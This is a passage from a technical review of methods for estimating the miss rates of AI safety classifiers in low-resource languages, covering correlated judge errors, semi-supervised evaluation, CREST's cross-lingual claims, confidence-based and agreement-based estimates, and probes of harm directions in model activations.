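Measurements on other tasks suggest that shared errors are normal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models. Yet one pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

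When the only verdicts are safe and unsafe, two classifiers that are both wrong about a message always agree, so the key quantity is how often their mistakes fall on the same messages. A correlation measures this, with 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for mistakes on exactly the same messages.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between the errors of language models that choose the better of two responses. One of their datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, concerns safety. On 300 of its pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 71% of the time on average, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.60. Three judges with this accuracy and correlation would agree on about 84% of pairs, and the three-classifier formula would put their accuracy at 91% rather than 71%.

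Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. On RewardBench, a more general set of response pairs, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between the leading models and small open-weight ones. Combining strong and weak models might therefore be a better way to estimate accuracy from agreement than combining leading models from different providers. Hossain and colleagues did not establish why the leading models share so many errors, so the same mixture may not work on another task.

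Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. The models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, where independent errors would have produced a rate of about 0.02%. The average correlation between errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

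9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

Labels from Dawid and Skene's method were right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for majority voting and about 94% for nine independent judges with the same individual error rates. Difficult items account for some of the shared mistakes, since all the judges are more likely to get them wrong. But Kohli found that grouping the items by how much people disagreed about them explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall, depending on how fine the groups were.

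None of these studies measured safety classifiers in a language with little data, where there are reasons to expect even more overlap. Many such classifiers learn from machine-translated safety data. Examples are HaloGuard, PolyGuard, CultureGuard and *CREST* (2025), which is intended for 100 languages. A translated corpus contains little local slang and few of the spellings that people use in private messages, so classifiers trained on different translated corpora may all fail to recognize them. Classifiers trained on translations of the same English dataset can also learn the same wrong labels. If a team uses one service to translate every message into English before classifying it, all its classifiers receive the same translation errors.

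### Adding a few gold labels

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by adding a small number of gold labels. Its method, Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation, also uses the classifiers' scores instead of only their verdicts. A classifier may flag both a comment that scores 0.97 for toxicity and one that scores 0.51, but the higher score is much stronger evidence. The method estimates how the scores of all the classifiers vary together, separately for toxic and harmless comments, so it doesn't need to assume that their errors are independent.

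It does this with a mixture model. Imagine plotting every comment as a point, with one axis for each classifier's score. The toxic comments form one cloud of points and the harmless comments another, and the two overlap. The model has to find the clouds when most points have no label. The fitting goes as follows:

1. Convert each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which spreads out the scores that bunch up near 0 and 1.
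2. Fix the labelled comments at their gold labels. Give every other comment a random starting label, with a probability of "toxic" equal to the classifiers' average score for it.
3. Estimate the prevalence and the shape of each cloud. The shape comes from placing a small smooth bump at every comment and adding up the bumps. An unlabelled comment counts towards each cloud in proportion to its probability of belonging there.
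4. Recalculate the probability that each unlabelled comment is toxic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for 1,000 rounds in all.

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. If p is the prevalence, and T and H are the heights of the toxic and harmless clouds at a comment's scores, then

probability of toxic = pT / (pT + (1 − p)H).

If 10% of comments are toxic, and a combination of scores is 20 times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones, a comment with those scores has a (20 × 0.1) / (20 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 69% probability of being toxic.

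The researchers estimate accuracy by drawing a label for each unlabelled comment from its final probability, keeping the gold labels where they have them, and scoring the classifiers against the combined labels. They repeat the draw many times and average the results. The same procedure works for any measure that compares scores with labels, so it could also be used to estimate a miss rate.

#### Results on Civil Comments

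The main experiments used 20 gold labels and 1,000 unlabelled items on five yes-or-no tasks: three hospital predictions, one chemistry task and Civil Comments. The method reduced the average estimation error by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the 20 labels alone, and the next best method reduced it by a factor of 2.4. The paper's abstract gives 2.4 as the new method's improvement over its closest competitor, but in the detailed results it is the competitor's improvement over using the labels alone.

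The gains on Civil Comments were more modest. About 11% of the comments are toxic. The seven classifiers are all versions of one small language model, DistilBERT, trained in three different ways. These are the average errors in their estimated accuracy, in percentage points, over 50 random samples of comments:

| Method | 20 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 5.95 | 4.03 | 2.43 |
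| Dawid and Skene's method | 4.82 | 4.65 | 4.46 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 5.03 | 2.88 | 1.90 |
| Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.14 |

Pseudo-labelling uses the labelled comments to estimate how scores relate to labels, then applies that relationship to the rest. With 100 labels, it beats the new method, which is barely better than using the gold labels alone. The new method is most useful when there are only about 20 labels.

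An error of 2.34 points is more than half the range of the classifiers' true accuracies, which run from 88.1% to 92.2%. Guessing 90% for all seven would have been off by 1.8 points on average, although nobody could have known beforehand that 90% was a good guess. A program that flagged nothing would be 89% accurate, so these figures are also little help in judging how many toxic comments the classifiers miss.

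Averaged over the 50 samples, the estimates were too high for six of the seven classifiers, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Each classifier's estimate errs consistently in one direction, so collecting more unlabelled comments would probably not help much. Shared errors are a plausible cause, since the seven classifiers are closely related and the average correlation between them is 0.81. The model allows scores to move together, but it will still place a toxic comment in the harmless cloud if every classifier scores it as harmless, unless the comment is one of the 20 with a gold label.

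The estimates are less accurate for measures that focus on toxic comments, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. The weakest classifier scored 40 out of 100 on this measure, but the average estimate was 60. Shanmugam and colleagues did not report how well the method estimates miss rates.

The method also needs several classifiers and a carefully chosen width for the bumps in step 3. On Civil Comments, the average error in estimated accuracy was 4.7 points with two classifiers, 3.1 with three and 2.2 with all seven. With 50 labels, one automatic rule for choosing the width led to an error of 2.2 points and another to 6.5, which is worse than using the 50 labels alone. A team with few gold labels would have trouble telling which rule suited its data.

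#### Why English labels won't do

The labelled and unlabelled items must come from the same distribution, as they do when annotators label a random subset of the messages. This rules out combining the plentiful gold labels in English with unlabelled messages in Tamil. The method would learn from the English comments that a score near zero means harmless, but in Tamil such a score may mean that the classifier cannot process the message.

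A developer could try to get round this by pooling messages in many languages and treating Tamil as a subgroup, but this works only if a given set of scores means the same thing in every language. Shanmugam and colleagues took a similar approach with hospital patients. They fitted the model to all the patients together and then estimated accuracy separately by age, sex and race, which made the error 2.4 to 5.3 times smaller than with labels alone. The assumption that scores mean the same thing in every group is more plausible for men and women in the same hospital records than for English and Tamil.

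The gold labels therefore have to come from the target language, and 20 may not be enough. The labelled samples in the experiments were chosen to contain at least one item from each class. In live traffic where 1% of messages are unsafe, a random sample of 20 contains no unsafe message 82% of the time, and a sample of 100 contains none 37% of the time. Searching for unsafe messages to label would provide some, but the labelled sample would no longer match the unlabelled sample.

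### Still untested where it is most needed

A search found no tests of agreement-based estimation on safety classifiers in low-resource languages. The evidence for these methods comes from data such as English comments, hospital records and noun phrases. Publishing a miss rate for Tamil or Amharic based on this evidence would be premature.

The methods would not be hard to test where gold labels already exist. For *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, two annotators labelled 1,440 chatbot responses and a third settled their disagreements. Qwen3Guard's verdicts matched the final labels on 84.7% of the responses and PolyGuard's on 59.0%. Arabic has far more data than most of the languages at issue, but these responses could be used for a first trial. Researchers could run several more classifiers on them, hide the gold labels, and see whether agreement alone gives estimates close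 to 84.7% and 59.0%. They could then reveal 20 labels at a time and measure how much each batch improves the estimates. Repeating the trial on dialect and slang would show whether the methods still work on messages where classifiers are most likely to make the same mistakes.

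## CREST: predicting accuracy in a language that was not tested

All the methods so far use at least some text in the target language. Developers also claim that their classifiers work in languages for which they have published no test results. *CREST* makes one of the broadest of these claims, training a classifier on 13 languages and presenting it as supporting 100. For most of those languages, any error rate is a prediction, which a developer can make by extrapolating from languages with test results or by using the classifier's confidence in its own verdicts.

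### How 13 languages came to stand for 100

Lavish Bansal and Naman Mishra of Repello AI built CREST on XLM-R, a language model already trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. The larger of CREST's two versions has about half a billion parameters, far fewer than most guard models. Like the embedding model used to compare RabakBench's translations, XLM-R tends to represent sentences with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, even when the sentences are in different languages. A classifier that learns to detect threats in Hindi may therefore detect them in Marathi too, which is called cross-lingual transfer.

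Bansal and Mishra also used XLM-R to choose the training languages:

1. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages by machine.
2. For each language, they averaged XLM-R's lists of numbers over all the prompts, which gave one point per language.
3. They sorted the points into eight clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each point in the group whose centre is nearest.
4. They picked between one and three training languages from each cluster.

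The 13 languages are Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese. Bansal and Mishra call them all high-resource, though this overstates the resources available for Swahili. The training data are 30,000 English items that people had labelled safe or unsafe, plus machine translations that keep the English labels.

The clusters mostly follow language families, with some odd exceptions. Malay is in a cluster with Chinese and Thai, while its close relative Indonesian is with Filipino and Esperanto. Swahili represents a cluster that also contains Hausa, Amharic, Somali and Malagasy, which belong to several families and use two scripts. XLM-R may place these languages close together partly because it had seen little text in any of them, which would be a poor reason to expect transfer. The explanation for choosing eight clusters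 can't be right as written, because it refers to the number with the highest "inertia", a measure of how spread out the languages are within their clusters, and inertia is highest when there is only one cluster.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers do better on languages similar to the one they were trained on. Bansal and Mishra trained one classifier only on Hindi and another only on Chinese. On six languages from Hindi's cluster, the Hindi classifier had an average F1 of 86.3 and the Chinese one 82.7. On six from Chinese's cluster, the Chinese classifier was only slightly ahead, at 85.8 to 85.1. Training on the target language made little difference. In Assamese, F1 was 84.7 after training on Assamese and 83.9 after training on Hindi. In Sindhi, the Hindi classifier slightly outperformed the one trained on Sindhi.

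### Which languages have results

The main results for CREST cover 27 languages: the 13 training languages, French, Italian, Portuguese, and 11 others that Bansal and Mishra class as low-resource. Some of the remaining languages contribute to pooled scores on multilingual test sets, but those scores don't show how well the classifier works in any one of them.

The main results come from six English test sets and their machine translations, which keep the English labels. Four of the six contain only items labelled unsafe, so they can reveal misses but not false alarms. The two kinds of test set give different results, so they are separated in the following average F1 scores for the larger version of CREST in English and the 11 low-resource languages.

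| Language | All six sets | Four sets with only unsafe items | Two sets with safe items too |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 88.7 | 81.7 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 90.2 | 78.5 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 89.8 | 79.4 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 88.7 | 80.8 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 89.5 | 78.0 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 88.4 | 78.4 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 90.0 | 74.2 |
| Sinhala | 84.0 | 87.3 | 77.5 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 87.2 | 77.6 |
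| Hausa | 83.9 | 88.4 | 74.9 |
| Pashto | 83.6 | 86.9 | 77.1 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 85.9 | 76.2 |

On the unsafe-only sets, the 11 languages average 88.4, almost the same as English. On the two sets with safe items, they average 77.5, about four points below English. CREST probably misses about as much harm in these translations as in English but wrongly flags more safe items. Thai is the clearest case, scoring higher than English on the unsafe-only sets but lowest of all on the other two.

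A program that flagged everything would score 100 on the four unsafe-only sets and about 67 on the other two, if half the items in those two are unsafe. Its average over all six would be 89, higher than CREST's in any language in the table. The same problem affects an experiment in which Bansal and Mishra trained a classifier on Hindi and Chinese together. The classifier's average rose in both clusters only because its scores rose on all four unsafe-only sets, even though they fell on both sets with safe items.

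F1 also makes differences in the miss rate look small. On StrongREJECT, one of the unsafe-only sets, CREST's F1 is 96.4 in English and 91.3 in Hausa. Because precision is always 100% on a set with no safe items, those scores correspond to miss rates of 7% and 16%.

CREST did much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful questions about particular cultures that was not translated from an English safety test. The larger version's F1 was 56.8, so it missed 60% of the questions. The smaller version missed 47%. Bansal and Mishra cite the weak result as a sign of what translated data leave out.

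### NVIDIA's claim for more than 20 languages

Joshi and colleagues make a more modest claim for CultureGuard, the NVIDIA classifier whose training labels went through a round-trip filter. They trained it on nine languages and state that it effectively supports over 20. They tested 20 in all, so the claim is an extrapolation for any other language.

The 11 languages outside the training set are Czech, Danish, Dutch, Finnish, Hebrew, Italian, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Swedish. All have plenty of text online, and most are European. The published results are averages over 17 languages per test, including nine from the training set. If the separate averages for those nine come from the same classifier, the other eight average 84.7 on CultureGuard's own prompts, compared with 85.2 for the nine. The gap is similarly small on the other tests.

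This is decent evidence of transfer to well-resourced languages, at least on translated text. But the average of 84.7 doesn't show that CREST works well in each of the eight languages, since seven scores of 88.2 and one of 60 would produce the same average. Nor does it show how well CREST would work in Amharic or Khmer. Joshi and colleagues leave testing on a broader set of unseen languages to future work.

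### Extrapolating from other languages

The simplest way to predict accuracy in an untested language is to use the score of a similar language. Hausa is in the same cluster as Amharic and scored 83.9, so a developer might expect about 84 in Amharic. A more careful developer would fit a statistical model to the scores of many languages, using features such as the amount of text available in each, and check it by leaving out one language at a time.

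*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a check of this kind on mathematics problems. Predictions of a left-out language's average score were off by 3.2 points, and predictions of a particular model's score in that language were off by about 6 points. The language features accounted for 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. Predicting that a language will be hard is therefore fairly easy, but predicting which model will fail in it is much harder. Results on ten problem templates in the target language largely solved this second problem.

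A developer needs the prediction for one particular classifier, and the model it is built on can make a large difference. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained to return a probability for each possible answer to a question, on 17 types of task, including content safety, in 14 languages. All 25 had an English accuracy between 87% and 91%. In Tamil, the eight built on a model called Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Hindi is in the same CREST cluster as Tamil, but the Hindi results gave little indication of this gap, since the average losses for different underlying models were within 1.7 points of each other.

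Transfer between low-resource languages also depends on the model. The 2026 paper *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tested small classifiers that read a language model's internal representations. Each was trained partly on examples in one low-resource language. With Gemma, average F1 was 0.91 both in that language and in other low-resource languages. With Llama, it fell from 0.80 in that language to 0.63 in the others.

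The amount of available text isn't a reliable guide either. Malay has far less text online than German, yet the models that Du and colleagues tested lost about the same in both, 1.6 and 1.7 points.

Machine translation can also inflate the scores that an extrapolation starts from. Du and colleagues compared human and language-model translations of the same test items. The decision models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. On a reading test in Tamil, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English with human translations, but only 6.2 points lower with machine translations. GPT-4.1 translated CREST's tests into most of the low-resource languages outside South Asia, so CREST's scores in those languages may be too high.

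#### Leaving out a language in MultiJail

Zhang and colleagues ran a test closer to safety classification, using the item response model they had fitted to chatbots' answers on MultiJail. They left out all responses in one language at a time, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted which of the missing responses were safe. The AUC, here the chance that a safe response is rated more likely to be safe than an unsafe one, averaged 0.875 and ranged from 0.765 to 0.910 across languages.

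Predictions from the average safety rate in each language scored 0.500, no better than a coin toss, as expected without any data on the missing language. Each chatbot's overall safety rate is a fairer baseline, and it scored 0.701. Zhang and colleagues did not test each prompt's average safety rate in the other languages as a baseline. Some prompts are dangerous in every language, so that baseline might account for much of the 0.875.

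AUC also measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. If every predicted chance of a safe response were 10 points too high, the AUC would be the same, but the predicted rate of unsafe responses would be 10 points too low. The result is encouraging for a developer who wants to know which prompts to check first in a new language, but it is much weaker support for publishing an error rate.

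#### English is not always the best case

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 chatbot configurations gave unsafe responses most often in English, although developers often assume that results will be somewhat worse in other languages. The 22 are all 16 Grok, all four DeepSeek and two of the five Claude configurations. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

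A chatbot might look safe in Bengali only because it did not understand the question. The researchers checked this for Grok in English and three low-resource languages, and excluding responses where it misunderstood the question changed the rates by less than one point. They also found the reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on a second test set, XSafety.

These results, like the AUC of 0.875, concern whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, and a classifier's errors may follow a different pattern. But CREST also shows a reversal on RedTeam-2K, another unsafe-only set, where it missed 29% of prompts in English and 21% in Thai.

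### Using the classifier's confidence

Most classifiers produce a probability as well as a verdict. If a classifier gives a message a 3% chance of being unsafe, it passes the message with 97% confidence. In a language where the classifier is well calibrated, verdicts with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time, and its average confidence equals its accuracy, so a developer could estimate its accuracy without labels. But a classifier that is well calibrated in English may not be in Tamil.

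Garg and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need calibrated probabilities, called average thresholded confidence. It works like this:

1. Run the classifier on labelled English messages and count its errors. Suppose it gets 8% of them wrong.
2. Find the confidence level that has 8% of the English messages below it. Suppose this is 82%.
3. Run the classifier on unlabelled messages in the target language and count how many fall below 82% confidence. If 15% do, predict an error rate of 15%.

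The method assumes only that, when the language changes, the number of messages below the threshold still equals the number that the classifier gets wrong. The messages in the two groups need not be the same.

Garg and colleagues tested this on other kinds of change, such as new groups of reviewers or blurred photographs. With one way of scoring confidence, the thresholded method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.6 points for Amazon reviews and 7.1 points for Civil Comments, compared with 2.4 and 11.0 points for averaging the confidence. The thresholded method did worst when the new data contained kinds of object absent from the training images, with average errors of 10 to 20 points. A language with its own slang and targets of abuse may well resemble that case more than a new group of Amazon reviewers.

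The method also predicts the overall error rate, which is not much use when harm is rare. The classifier in the first section's example has an error rate of only 1.1% but misses 30% of unsafe messages. A developer could set a separate threshold for the messages that the classifier passes. In that example, 0.3% of passed messages are unsafe, so the developer would set the threshold just above the least confident 0.3%. Garg and colleagues did not test this variation, and a slight change in confidence from one language to another could easily double the estimate.

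### How confidence changes across languages

Du and colleagues did not test average thresholded confidence, but they measured whether confidence falls along with accuracy. Across all tasks and languages, accuracy was 3.5 points lower than in English, while confidence was only 1.8 points lower. The mismatch was worse for safety tasks, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. In Swahili, accuracy on safety tasks fell by about 15 points, but a developer who assumed that accuracy fell as much as confidence would have predicted a drop of about 3.

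The same problem affects products that act automatically when confidence is high. Du and colleagues chose a threshold for each model so that 95% of the English answers above it were right. With the same threshold, 90.6% were right in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the share of wrong answers roughly doubled. A new threshold chosen with 500 labelled items in the target language brought accuracy back to 94.9%, and one chosen with 50 items brought it to 93.7%.

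In a different experiment, confidence fell more than accuracy did. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial decision models on 1,000 requests to a voice assistant in each of 51 languages. The models had to identify what the user wanted. When a model got the same request right in both English and another language, it was more likely to be at least 90% confident in English, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. In a smaller sample, one model's accuracy was 15 points lower in Swahili than in English, but the share of its answers with at least 90% confidence was 31 points lower. Accuracy predicted from confidence could therefore be too low on this task.

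The two experiments use different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. But their results make the bias hard to correct, because a developer without labels can't tell whether confidence in the target language is too high or too low.

A model's internal activations are another signal besides a classifier's stated confidence. *Shared Doubt* (2026) describes a small program that uses them to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. The program worked in languages for which it had no labels, but less well the more distant they were from the training language. The languages that lack labels are often distant ones with few speakers online.

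### Agreement on a line

Another approach uses many classifiers at once. When researchers plot the accuracy of many neural networks on familiar data against their accuracy on new data, the points often lie close to a straight line. A developer could use this line to predict any network's accuracy on the new data, but drawing it requires labels for that data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead plotted how often pairs of networks agree on each kind of data, which requires no labels, and got almost the same line.

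The relationship is straightest on a transformed scale. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy in target language) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy in English) + b,

and a and b come from the agreement rates. Suppose that one pair of classifiers agrees on 95% of English messages and 86.8% of messages in the target language, and another pair on 85% and 73.5%. This gives a = 0.8 and b = −0.2. A classifier with 92% accuracy in English should then have about 82% in the target language. In practice the line would come from many pairs.

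The method has a built-in check, because when the agreement rates did not lie on a line, accuracy didn't either, as with a set of images of cancer tissue. When the agreement rates did lie on a line, the predictions were off by at most two points on average. Most of the evidence comes from images, with at least 150 networks for most datasets. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the finding to language models on question answering, including models trained on different collections of text.

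Tamil would probably be a hard case. The 25 decision models had similar accuracy in English but fell into two groups in Tamil, so no single line could fit them all. The check might reveal this, because models from different groups would probably agree less in Tamil. It would not reveal a mistake that all the classifiers share, because a shared mistake raises their agreement, as it did in the Civil Comments section.

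### Check models that learn to disagree

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, tried to make shared mistakes less of a problem. Their method trains a group of check models on the same labelled data as the classifier, then runs them on the unlabelled messages. When most check models disagree with the classifier on a message, the method assumes the classifier is wrong, marks the message as an error and uses the majority's answer as a provisional label. It then trains a new group of check models, giving the provisional labels a small weight, and repeats the process. The estimated accuracy is the share of messages not marked as errors at the end.

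For this to work, the check models must usually be right where the classifier is right. Where it is wrong, they must be right or give varied answers. Chen and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on 59 tasks, including sentiment classification. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the method cut the estimation error by at least 70% compared with earlier methods.

Variety among the check models helps less with a safety classifier, which has only two possible verdicts. If an image classifier mistakes a zebra for a horse, one check model can answer "donkey" and another "deer", and their disagreement will expose the error even though both are wrong. With two verdicts, a check model has to be right to disagree with a wrong one. If the classifier passes a threat in unfamiliar slang and the check models, trained on English data, all pass it too, the method counts the classifier's verdict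 as correct.

A search found no tests of average thresholded confidence, agreement-on-the-line or self-training ensembles on safety classifiers in languages without labels.

### Harm that the classifier passes with confidence

Garg and colleagues' impossibility result, described in the first section, applies to all of these methods. Without further assumptions, the same unlabelled messages and outputs are consistent with many different error rates.

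Suppose a classifier flags 300 of 1,000 messages, 60 of them wrongly, and passes the other 700, of which 90 are unsafe, for a total of 150 errors. If 150 messages also fall below the confidence threshold, the predicted error rate of 15% is exactly right. But suppose 200 of the messages counted as correctly passed, all with high confidence, contain a local expression that the developer takes for a greeting. If the expression is really a threat, those 200 messages are errors too, and the true error rate is 35%. The predicted rate is still 15%, because the text and the classifier's outputs are the same.

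| | Expression is a greeting | Expression is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Messages below the confidence threshold | 150 | 150 |
| Predicted error rate | 15% | 15% |
| True error rate | 15% | 35% |
| Miss rate | 27% | 55% |

This is the most worrying failure for a safety classifier, and there is good reason to expect it, because a classifier learns to flag text that resembles the unsafe examples in its training data. A threat in unfamiliar slang may resemble none of them, so the classifier gives it a low probability of being unsafe and passes it with high confidence. On RabakBench, Perspective missed nearly all the unsafe Tamil items. If it passed most of them with high confidence, average thresholded confidence would have predicted a low error rate.

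A sharp fall in confidence is therefore a useful warning, but steady confidence is not evidence that a classifier works. A few labels are much more informative. If native speakers read a random sample of 50 of the 700 passed messages, they should find about six unsafe ones if the expression is a greeting and about 21 if it is a threat.

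## LoDNA: probing whether a model represents harm alike across languages

When a classifier passes a harmful message with high confidence, its output doesn't reveal the mistake, but researchers can look for signs of it inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a simple test or small classifier that researchers apply to the activations to see what they encode. If the activations for harmful and harmless texts differ in the same consistent way in English and Hausa, the model has information that could help it tell them apart in Hausa. Researchers built LoDNA, a set of harmful prompts in four African languages, to look for such shared differences.

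### From activations to a harm score

The simplest probe needs only averages:

1. Run harmful and harmless English texts through the model, and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token of each text.
2. Average the activations of each group and subtract: r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless). This is the difference-of-means direction.
3. Run texts in the target language through the model. For a text with activations h, the harm score is (h · r)/|r|, where the dot product h · r multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results, and |r| is the length of r.
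4. Compare the scores of harmful and harmless texts in that language.

Suppose a layer has two numbers instead of thousands. The English averages in the table below give r = (5, 2) − (1, −1) = (4, 3), which has length 5.

| Texts | Average activations | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (5, 2) | 5.2 |
| English, harmless | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| Target language, harmful | (0, 2) | 1.2 |
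| Target language, harmless | (−2, 1) | −1.0 |

The average scores of harmful and harmless texts differ by 5 points in English and 2.2 in the target language, so the retained signal is 44%. If no text is more than one point from its group's average, every harmful text in the target language still scores higher than every harmless one, and the AUC is 1. But a developer who sets the threshold at 2.7, halfway between the English averages, will miss every harmful text in the target language.

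### Four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a chatbot should decline, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers on the team corrected the translations, then rewrote each one in wording that local people would use, so every prompt has a literal and a localised version.

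They measured how much of the English direction reappears in each language at layer 16. If d is the average for harmful texts minus the average for harmless texts in the target language, then

retained component = (r · d)/(r · r) × 100%.

These are the results for the literal versions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
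| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%. The localised wording changed the figures by at most 3.2 points. Oppong and colleagues conclude that safety training in English barely transfers to these languages, and that the models have no universal representation of harm.

This conclusion is much less secure because the harmless texts came from different sources. The English texts came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi texts from a translation corpus, and the texts for the other three languages from versions of Aya, a general instruction dataset. The difference d therefore includes any difference in topic, length and style between Do-Not-Answer and these sources. The English texts apparently also varied between comparisons, because r · r for Qwen ranges from 234 in the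 Twi comparison to 325 in the Swahili one.

Half of the figures in the table are negative, which means the harmful texts scored, on average, as less harmful than the harmless ones. Mistral is unlikely to represent harm backwards in Swahili, and a mismatch between text sources is a simpler explanation. The published cosines also imply that d is 28% to 60% as long as r. The models do separate the two groups of texts in these languages, but mostly along other directions. Those directions could reflect a different representation of harm or just different sources.

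Oppong and colleagues also found that the directions for literal and localised prompts are nearly identical, with cosines of 0.95 or more. They take this as evidence that the models handle the two versions alike. But both directions are computed by subtracting the same harmless average, so a large gap between the sources would make them look similar even if the models handled the two versions differently.

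### The case for a shared direction

An earlier study, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), reached almost the opposite conclusion. Wang, Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages, computed a refusal direction in each, and found that the directions were roughly parallel. They call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, which excludes Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language they tested.

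The two studies may disagree because they tested different languages, with only English in common. The models can't explain the disagreement, since both studies used the same versions of Llama and Qwen. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) helps to test the language explanation because it used the same models and extended Wang and colleagues' data to 23 languages, including Amharic and Swahili. A direction computed from ten well-resourced languages separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, and well above chance in all of them.

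The remaining possible explanations are the measures and the texts. Harm scores in low-resource languages were lower in this study too, so the retained component can be small even when the AUC is high, as in the two-number example. A negative component normally rules out a high AUC, because it means that the average harmful text scores below the average harmless one. Yet Qwen has negative values for Amharic and Swahili in LoDNA and separates harmful from harmless texts well in this study. The layers were adjacent (16 and 15), so depth is an unlikely cause. The clearest remaining difference is that Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless prompts into every language. Running LoDNA's harmful prompts against matched harmless ones would settle the question, but a search found no such test.

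Wang and colleagues' method also makes finding a shared direction more likely. Before computing each direction, they kept only the harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse. This probably removed many of the Yoruba prompts, since Llama answered 83% of the harmful prompts in that language.

In other cases, the result can depend heavily on the layer. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the analysis on a larger Qwen model in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. At layer 30, the best layer for English, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one (cosine −0.01). The two directions aligned best at layers 35 to 40. A developer who checked only layer 30 would have concluded that the model had no shared signal for harm in Bashkir.

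### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Good separation between harmful and harmless prompts can also mislead, because a probe may detect something other than harm. The standard harmful prompts are mostly blunt requests for help with crimes, while the harmless ones are everyday instructions. Balani and Panda (2026) found in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that prompt length alone separates two such sets with an AUC of 0.69.

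LoDNA trained probes on English activations and tested them in nine other languages, using two sets of prompts. One set pairs harmful requests with unrelated everyday instructions. The other, XSTest, pairs them with harmless questions in similar wording, such as how to kill a computer process. Prompt length alone gives an AUC of only 0.53 on XSTest. These are some of the probes' AUCs for Qwen2.5, one of the models LoDNA tested.

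| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, the probe does little better than chance on look-alikes. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width and a developer accepts a 10% false alarm rate, an AUC of 0.977 corresponds to a miss rate of about 6%, and an AUC of 0.561 to about 86%. A second model, Aya Expanse, showed the same pattern.

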